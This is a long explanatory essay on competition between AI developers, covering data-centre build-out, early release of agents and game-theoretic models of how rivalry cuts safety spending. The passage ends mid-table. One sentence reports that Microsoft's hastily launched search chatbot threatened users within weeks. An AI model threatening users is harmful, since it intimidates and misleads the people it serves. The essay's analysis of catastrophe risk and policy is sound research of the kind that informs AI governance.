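# How competition between AI developers drives data-centre construction, early release of agents and spending on safety

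## The argument and the parties to the race

An AI race is a rivalry in which AI developers gain from reaching a capability or a market before others do. Many researchers, and some of the companies themselves, have argued that this rivalry leaves everyone less safe because it pushes companies to build data centres faster than they otherwise would and to release AI systems before those systems are safe. The argument took shape between 2013 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. It may well be right, but customer demand, optimism about the technology and plain error can produce much the same behaviour, so speed alone doesn't show that companies are responding to their rivals.

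### Who takes part

The main parties to the race are the frontier developers, or labs, which are companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba in China. The Chinese companies have far less money to spend. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), Zhipu AI raised a total of about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

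The labs depend on chip sellers, above all Nvidia, and on cloud companies that rent out computing power, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These roles overlap. Google trains its own models and rents computing power to others, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. All three cloud companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for AI safety. Its other members are Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Suppliers and labs sometimes want different things. Nvidia has called US controls on chip exports "misguided", while Anthropic has asked for tighter ones.

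Governments buy AI and sponsor it. The US Department of Defense asked for roughly $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan promised faster approval of AI infrastructure and more government purchasing. The Bennett School (2026), a public-policy school at Cambridge, says the administration chose to boost Silicon Valley's leading companies. China's main plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI applications through existing industries.

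The most important product here is the agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Unlike a program that only answers questions, an agent can act on other people's computers and accounts. The build-out is the construction of data centres, with their chips and power supply, for training and running AI. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause harm.

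### Five steps from rivalry to harm

The argument runs as follows:

1. Being first carries a large prize.
2. Speed and safety draw on the same money, chips and time.
3. Much of the harm falls on others.
4. No firm can count on its rivals to hold back.
5. So firms build capacity early and release agents early, and some of those agents harm outsiders.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the usual reasons from business research why a firm might profit from being first. It can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who will find it costly to switch, and acquire chips, data and researchers while these are scarce. The paper also acknowledges that late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find this often outweighs the benefit of going first. Askell and colleagues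 therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, where the first-mover advantage is at least moderate. If that advantage is small, firms have much less reason to trade safety for speed.

It seems hard to deny that speed and safety compete for resources, since testing a system takes staff and computing power and delays its release. In Askell and colleagues' argument, a dollar spent on safety may add something to speed, as long as it adds less than a dollar spent elsewhere. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. This is plausible for research, because researchers cannot study a capability that no model has, but the weeks of testing before a launch still delay release.

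Askell and colleagues illustrate harm to others with Volkswagen, which in 2018 recalled over 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the sale a negative externality. Similarly, a biased AI tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial hurts the accused rather than the court that bought it. In a large enough disaster, a developer also loses no more than it is able to pay. Drug companies, too, profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't obviously race to the bottom on safety. The best explanation Askell and colleagues offer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, this step of the argument depends on the law at least as much as on the technology.

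Rivals have difficulty trusting one another because outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is keeping a promise to develop carefully. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are a developer's own rules on which dangers it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Most such measures remain voluntary. Felstead adds that competitors who agree to hold back together may fear prosecution under antitrust law, and that this fear can deter them even where no court would find against them.

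The conclusion covers two kinds of haste, in building data centres and in releasing agents, and each needs different evidence. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a bet that computing power will stay important. A firm with no rivals would also build if it expected this, so the construction alone is weak evidence of a race. There is at least some testimony about the motive for early release. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) recall in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that when Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella announced that a race was starting that day. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about what could be fixed later. Within weeks the chatbot had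 threatened users. Microsoft's leaders were plainly thinking about rivals, but it is harder to say whether they would have tested for longer without any.

### Two games with different answers

Game theory makes the fourth step more exact. Suppose firms A and B each choose between care, which means finishing the safety work before release, and haste. Each cell in the tables below lists A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

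The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B takes care | B hastens |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hastens** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 from haste and 3 from care. If B chooses haste, A gets 1 from haste and 0 from care. A therefore does better with haste either way. B faces the same choice, so both firms choose haste and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because A would still do better with haste even if it were certain that B would take care.

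Now change one payoff. Let a firm that hastens against a careful rival get 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers desert it after an accident or because a court makes it pay. The result is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts:

| | B takes care | B hastens |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hastens** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

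A firm's best reply is now to take care if the other does, and still to rush if the other rushes. A's best choice therefore depends on p, the probability it assigns to B taking care. On average, care is worth 3p to A and haste is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so care is better when p is above one half. If being the only careful firm were worse, say −2 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 75% confident that B would take care.

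Askell and colleagues set out the same comparison in general form. A firm is more willing to take care when it has more trust in its rival, when mutual care has a higher payoff, when mutual haste has a lower one, and when it has less to gain from hastening alone or less to lose from being careful alone. Repeated interaction also helps, because a firm that hastens today can expect its rival to retaliate tomorrow. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt. They also note that real firms choose degrees of care, and that a company may neglect safety without deciding to because it didn't foresee the consequences, which would be an error that no payoff table describes.

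Neither table has a column for the public. A 2023 essay in Time argues that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the investors and researchers involved care a great deal. The omission matters because even a monopolist would spend too little on protecting people who can neither sue it nor stop buying from it. So the claim about competition has to be that rivalry makes firms less careful than they would be anyway.

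### Where the argument came from

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had built a formal model of an AI race by 2013. One of the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 was that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, explained that they might not cooperate because whoever reaches a breakthrough first takes the money, prestige and market power. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated two dangers that others had tended to conflate: the risks of an actual race, such as corner-cutting and conflict, and the risks of talking as if there were one.

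OpenAI then wrote the worry into its 2018 Charter. The company feared that the late stages of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for precautions. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and assist that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the Charter also committed the company to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believed safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

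OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. According to a press report, index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, these leave out the old promise to step aside for a rival and imply that the company will put its competitiveness first. The second claim seems strained, because the report supports it with a sentence from OpenAI's *Our principles*, where the company calls itself a much larger force than it was and promises to be open about changes to its principles. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the old promise still holds.

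The 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues put the worry in economic terms. All three of its authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so much of the case against racing came from inside a company that was taking part. Hendrycks and colleagues broadened the argument in 2023, discussing a military race and a corporate race in turn. They said they believed that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They also cited the Ford Pinto, two Boeing crashes and the Bhopal gas leak. Bhopal is a poor comparison because, by their own account, the plant's owner was cutting costs as profits fell, not hurrying a product to market. By 2025 the idea had reached a textbook. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", something that makes every other danger more likely and more severe.

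### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race, states build weapons to gain a lead or to stop the other side from gaining one. After a round of building, both sides are in more danger and possibly neither is ahead. The stakes can make extreme risks look acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who prefer a 10% chance of human extinction to a 99% chance of losing a war.

A patent race between firms is milder. The first firm to cross the finish line gets the largest reward, and society may get more innovation but also duplicated research. Ordinary market competition has no finish line, and several firms can prosper at once. It can also involve a collective action problem that benefits the public. In a price war, every seller would be better off if all of them kept prices up, but buyers gain because they don't.

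The rivalry among AI developers has elements of all these. Askell and colleagues start from the patent race but allow that AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. The rivalry also has a military side, though people have often treated it separately. The Future of Life Institute (2017) pointed out that the Asilomar principle on an "AI arms race" covered only lethal autonomous weapons, and that a different principle dealt with racing companies. The arms-race comparison may mislead even for rivalry between states. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly.

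Critics of the phrase "arms race" think it is both inaccurate and harmful. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the arms-race story misunderstands the risks and creates new ones. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in *Nature*, argues that talk of all-powerful AI fuels competition between nations and benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

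The stag hunt shows how a phrase could feed a rivalry. A firm or government that keeps hearing that its rival is racing will lower its estimate of p, and once p falls below the threshold, haste becomes its best move, even if the rival had meant to take care. The rival sees the haste and lowers its own estimate in turn. In a prisoner's dilemma these beliefs wouldn't matter, because haste is the best move regardless. The critics' case therefore depends on the race being a stag hunt, the more hopeful of the two games, or at least on leaders acting on beliefs that better information could change.

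The most detailed recent version is Transformer's, which draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. It cites OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan, which mentioned China more than 30 times and gave beating China as a reason to speed up data-centre construction. Transformer also reports that China's AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards it, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would need to. This is evidence against the view that the two governments are racing each other to AGI, but it is weaker evidence against a race among companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and China's plans have no bearing on how closely OpenAI, Anthropic and Google watch one another.

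## Why a firm in a race spends less on safety

In the two payoff tables, firms could choose only care or haste, but several researchers have built models in which firms choose among degrees of care. Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which came out as a journal article in 2016.

### How a lead pays for safety

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

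A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the model, a team with no rivals would choose s = 1, because the only drawback of precautions is that they can make a team fall behind. All the danger therefore comes from rivalry. This isolates the effect of rivalry, but it also assumes part of the conclusion, since a real monopolist might skimp on safety to save money.

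Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can still win by choosing a level just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is roughly what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

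s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or more simply s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without letting the second team overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and e = 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and the risk is 60%. It can't choose a higher level without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth about 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero.

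These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a real company's lead in the model's units. A lead of 0.2 means that the second team could catch up by giving up 0.2 of safety. The model is more useful for showing that the leader has little room for safety when a rival is close, and even less when the teams are hostile to each other. This holds although a disaster is the worst outcome for any team in the model.

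### What rivals know about each other

To work out the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by dropping precautions. They then compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two combinations of e and µ:

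| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams don't know their own capability. The paper argues that AI researchers were close to this position when it was written, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is harder to believe of companies that now publish test scores with every release.

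When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. Even a strong leader takes risks if capabilities are public and the second team is close behind. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when enmity is at its highest, but it can be safer when enmity is lower and µ is small, as the two-team figures on the right of the table show. The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know, but its formulas do not support this in every case.

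The result also depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption in a model of two rival states. They add a decisiveness parameter, m, which controls how reliably the better performer wins. If one state's score is 0.2 higher after subtracting safety, that state wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. The original model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

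More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then buys a larger increase in the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger except in very decisive races. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, openness becomes the riskier arrangement once decisiveness (m) passes about 6. Similarly, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, a trailing state that isn't very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

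Whether AI companies should reveal more about their progress depends on the first-mover advantage, or how much a small lead is worth. If latecomers can copy the leader cheaply, openness should mostly calm the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with examples from history. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is a good example of a false belief feeding a build-up, but missile counts are little evidence about precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists grew surer of how much uranium a bomb needed. In 1939 and 1940 scientists' estimates had ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and they were still publishing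 important results openly. By 1942 the US government was confident enough to spend heavily on the project. But the United States had entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also change the model so that the risk of disaster depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. This change matters more for AI agents, because when several companies sell agents at once, a company that is losing the race can still cause a disaster. The change makes the race more dangerous. Each state still loses performance by being careful, but its own care now only partly determines the risk. When neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, each chooses only 55% as much safety if both states' precautions count equally as it would if only the winner's counted, provided it was taking some risk to begin with.

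### Whether more firms make it worse

In the table, five teams are always at least as dangerous as two, and usually much more so. Armstrong and colleagues find one exception, when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Adding teams then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. The exception seems to matter little in practice, because at this level of enmity five teams are safer than two only when the risk is already about 5% or lower.

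*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In its model, each firm divides a budget between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its budget into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

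The paper also identifies a critical number of firms above which the risk of doom is so high that reaching AGI has negative expected value, yet the firms race anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that doom is worth −300 to every firm, and that the risk of doom is 30%. The expected value of winning is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. If a rival wins, the expected value is −90, because doom also harms the firms that stayed out. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects somebody to build it would rather do so itself.

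Dziuda explains the result in much the same way in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where two of the authors work. According to the article, this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AI while spending billions on it. That is plausible, but an executive who believed that his company was more careful than its rivals would also give the same warnings and spend the same money.

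Firms in the model can also do better by committing to go slowly. If one company convincingly commits to being safer, its competitors should slow down too. This gives more reason for hope than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival's caution gives a firm no reason to be cautious. But Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that firms in the model choose only once, so the model doesn't show whether they would keep to a slow pace. Other models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let firms change speed as they go.

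*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a competition in which each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make a player more competitive, but the player with the loosest restrictions sets the risk of catastrophe for everyone. In the model, a single developer is fairly safe, two rivals are the most dangerous case, and each additional rival makes the players less reckless.

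In a crowded field, a small loosening of restrictions is unlikely to change who wins. The benefit of loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The result holds when players value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe. However, the player who most wants to win determines how much restraint the group can sustain, so a new entrant keener to win than everyone else could still reduce that restraint.

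It isn't obvious whether Polborn's model or the 2026 model fits AI better. In Polborn's, restraint costs no money, so a new entrant doesn't shrink anyone's budget. In the 2026 model, more firms means less money for each, whereas a real new lab usually brings its own investors. In all three models a race is more dangerous than a single developer, but they differ on whether a fifth lab adds much to the danger from the first four.

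### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

A richer firm is not necessarily safer, even though it can pay for both speed and safety. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can also make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but they increase the risk of doom when there are more. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

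Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find a similar reversal, but theirs depends on the technology. In their model, firms buy computing power (compute) and split it between performance and safety. The parameter α measures how fast safety improves as a firm devotes more compute to it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. If the firms are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer when θ is greater than α/β and more dangerous when θ is smaller.

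Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and that a firm doubles its compute for both purposes. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41% if θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall by 29% if θ is 2. A policy that makes chips scarce, such as an export control or a tax, could therefore raise or lower the danger depending on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier systems.

The subsidies in this paper are discounts on compute, which a firm can spend on either purpose. A large enough discount for one firm can bring the risk close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety, but a small discount can increase the risk. Subsidising the more careful firm does not always help either, since its rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that it helps reliably only when the rival thinks safety is far easier than the careful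 firm does, and when only the winner can cause a disaster. They solved the model at many combinations of values, so these results are patterns across those cases and have not been proved.

Jensen and colleagues cite a model by Han and colleagues in which rewarding safe development and taxing unsafe development can both reduce risk, although the taxes can also suppress useful innovation.

### Does safety really cost speed?

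Every result so far depends on the assumption that safety reduces speed or competitive strength. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, but use µ to vary the strength of the trade-off. With two teams, the highest enmity and public capabilities, the risk is 67% if µ is 1, 42% if µ is 2 and 10% if µ is 10. As µ approaches zero, teams take no precautions. They therefore suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where skipping precautions gains a team little.

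In Jensen and colleagues' model, a low θ means a weak trade-off between safety and performance, and a negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. When θ is low, cheaper compute makes the race safer. Helping the weaker firm catch up is also a good idea in this case, whereas under a strong trade-off it would push both firms to spend less on safety.

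A little evidence suggests that the trade-off is weak for some kinds of safety. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, which found that language models trained to be harmless improved with size at much the same rate as models trained to be helpful. But the study examined how models behave in conversation, not the cost of testing whether an agent will break into other people's computers or of delaying a launch until that testing is done.

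The argument can also hold if only some safety work puts a firm at a disadvantage. A firm will do any safety work that pays for itself, whether or not it has rivals. Training an agent to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so competition may increase spending on it. But competition also pushes firms to cut work that customers don't notice, such as testing for rare disasters or protecting people who never bought the product. A company in a race could therefore have a large and growing safety budget and still neglect the work that matters most to outsiders, so total safety spending is a poor test of the argument.

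A weak trade-off between safety and capability also has a drawback. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability. This would give a firm more reason to do the research, but the next and more dangerous system would arrive sooner.

Gan also questions whether safety has to take resources from speed. A lab uses some of its compute to serve customers, so it could move part of that to safety without delaying its research. His baseline lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over 18 months. These probabilities come from assumptions about risk and are not estimates.

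His calculation is for one lab under a regulator, with a deadline in place of a rival. A lab that did this on its own would have slower or scarcer products to sell and would lose customers to its competitors. It would keep its place in the race to AGI but lose its place in the market, which provides much of the money for the next round of chips.

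## When rivals race and when they hold back

In most of the models above, firms choose once and cannot react to each other. Economists have recently worked out when the threat of retaliation is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without a regulator.

### A rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed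 g.

Each firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits.

Suppose that α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and g is 0.5, and that firms discount future profits at r = 15% a year. The yearly rate of disaster is a constant h whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. If both firms pace, their profits grow by 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% a year without risk, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profit. If both race from the threshold, profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster occurs, and each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + h) = 1/(h + 0.05) times that profit. Pacing is therefore worth more to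 both firms when h exceeds 5% a year.

That alone doesn't settle what they will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, both firms would earn more by taking care. The outcome has to be an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its own. The paper derives two cutoffs for the hazard, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which in this example are 5% and 10%:

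| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 7% a year | 10 | 8.3 | Both |
| 12% a year | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

Below 5%, a firm that goes at full speed gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to pace forever. Both firms prefer the race, so they are not trapped in it. Any argument for slowing down must be based on harm to other people, which the model leaves out.

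Pacing can last when the hazard is above 5%, because each firm sees at once if the other speeds up and responds by racing. At a hazard of 7%, breaking away reduces a firm's value from 10 to 8.3.

But racing can also last. Suppose a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of the threshold while its rival races on. It gives up (1 − g)α, or 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, to avoid a 7% hazard. If the rival slowed too, the firm would give up only 5 points, because the rival's progress would also reduce the firm's profit more slowly. A firm that is level with its rival has even less reason to slow down alone, since the rival would then lead and the danger would remain. In one of the paper's examples, slowing alone would lose the leader only about 1.5% of its value, but that is enough to keep it racing.

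Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, it may start too late. Firms that have passed the threshold must pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 7%, two evenly matched firms would wait if safety could catch up within about 20 months, but would otherwise race forever. At 12%, they would wait up to nearly four years. Faster safety research helps because firms then lose less by holding back. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%.

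All of this assumes that the firms know the hazard. Two firms that believed it was 3% would race even if it were really 12%, and it would look to an outsider as if competition had caused the race.

The model also has no case of a firm without a rival, so it is hard to say how much of the haste comes from rivalry. Part of α, the gain from each unit of progress, may be business taken from the other firm. If half of it is, a lone firm would gain only 0.1 per unit and would race whenever the hazard was below 5%, while two rivals might race at hazards up to 10%. Rivalry would then explain the racing only between 5% and 10%, because a lone firm would also race below 5%.

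*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) directly compares rivals with a monopolist. In this companion model, the danger comes only from advancing the technology, the hazard never falls as the technology advances, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If rivals can see immediately when one of them stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that keeps expecting its rival to stop at any moment. With one set of values from the paper's example, a monopolist would stop after 1.9 units of development and the leading rival would stop between 1.9 and 3.5. Competition can therefore add considerable danger, though a monopolist also takes risks.

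### What rivals cannot see

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and attribute the difficulty to delays in learning what rivals are doing and to a lack of trust.

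If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, it keeps going in the meantime, so the rival falls behind while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. That equilibrium doesn't exist if each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped and the hazard eventually outweighs the profit from going on.

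A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a case where each rational firm would stop at once if the other did. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race forever. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news that a rival has stopped can make matters worse, because a firm that expects to hear quickly may prefer to let its rival stop first. With moderate trust, this temptation can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though fast enough news restores it.

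AI companies can also hide progress by keeping their best models in-house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. The rival can then race, but it cannot erase that lead. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough.

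How short the lag must be depends on the hazard and on how much a lead is worth. In the worked example, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to 4.7 years when the hazard is 7%, but only about one year when it is 5.5%. If the rivalry is fiercer, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.4, the limit at a 7% hazard falls to less than one year. A few months of secrecy would therefore matter most when a lead is very valuable or when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

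The paper suggests that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, which tests AI models, could shorten the lag. In the earlier models, openness could make a race more dangerous because rivals could see that they were close. In this one, it helps because they can see whether the other side is still holding back. But the model assumes that a system causes no danger before deployment, which leaves out accidents with systems that a company uses only internally.

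The same amount of secret research can become more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed research, the faster it would advance. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later.

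As this window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. Once it falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. In all these cases, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to race. The timings depend on assumed national payoffs, but the mechanism should also apply to companies if their stock of chips keeps growing while they hold back.

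### The prize and the shared danger

These models show when racing can persist, but not how much of the haste comes from each cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to work this out for three labs. The modelled period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

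The danger comes from using a powerful system and from training a more powerful one. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value and one of them also wins a prize three times as large. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three are level.

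Gan calls the cut in total hazard when all three labs take one more month "the value of a month", and it is highest when labs are moving fast. If only one lab takes the extra month, the hazard falls by just a third of this value, because the other two carry on as before. That lab also loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff, 0.25% from receiving it later and 2.5% from a lower chance of winning the prize. It will therefore keep hurrying unless a third of the value of a month exceeds 2.75%, which requires the full value to exceed 8.25%.

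If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, all three take the extra month. The danger falls by the full value of a month, and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. Each lab loses only the 0.25% from being paid later, so going much more slowly makes sense.

The gap between 8.25% and 0.25% has two causes. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one firm's speed that falls on others and that the firm does not count. In this model the others are the rival labs, and the public's losses don't enter at all. Gan separates the causes by removing each in turn. To remove the contest, he awards the prize by a lottery that ignores speed. To remove the externality, he makes each lab count all the hazard that its own research adds to the industry:

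| | Least value of a month for which labs will wait | Computing power for capability research | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes (the race) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
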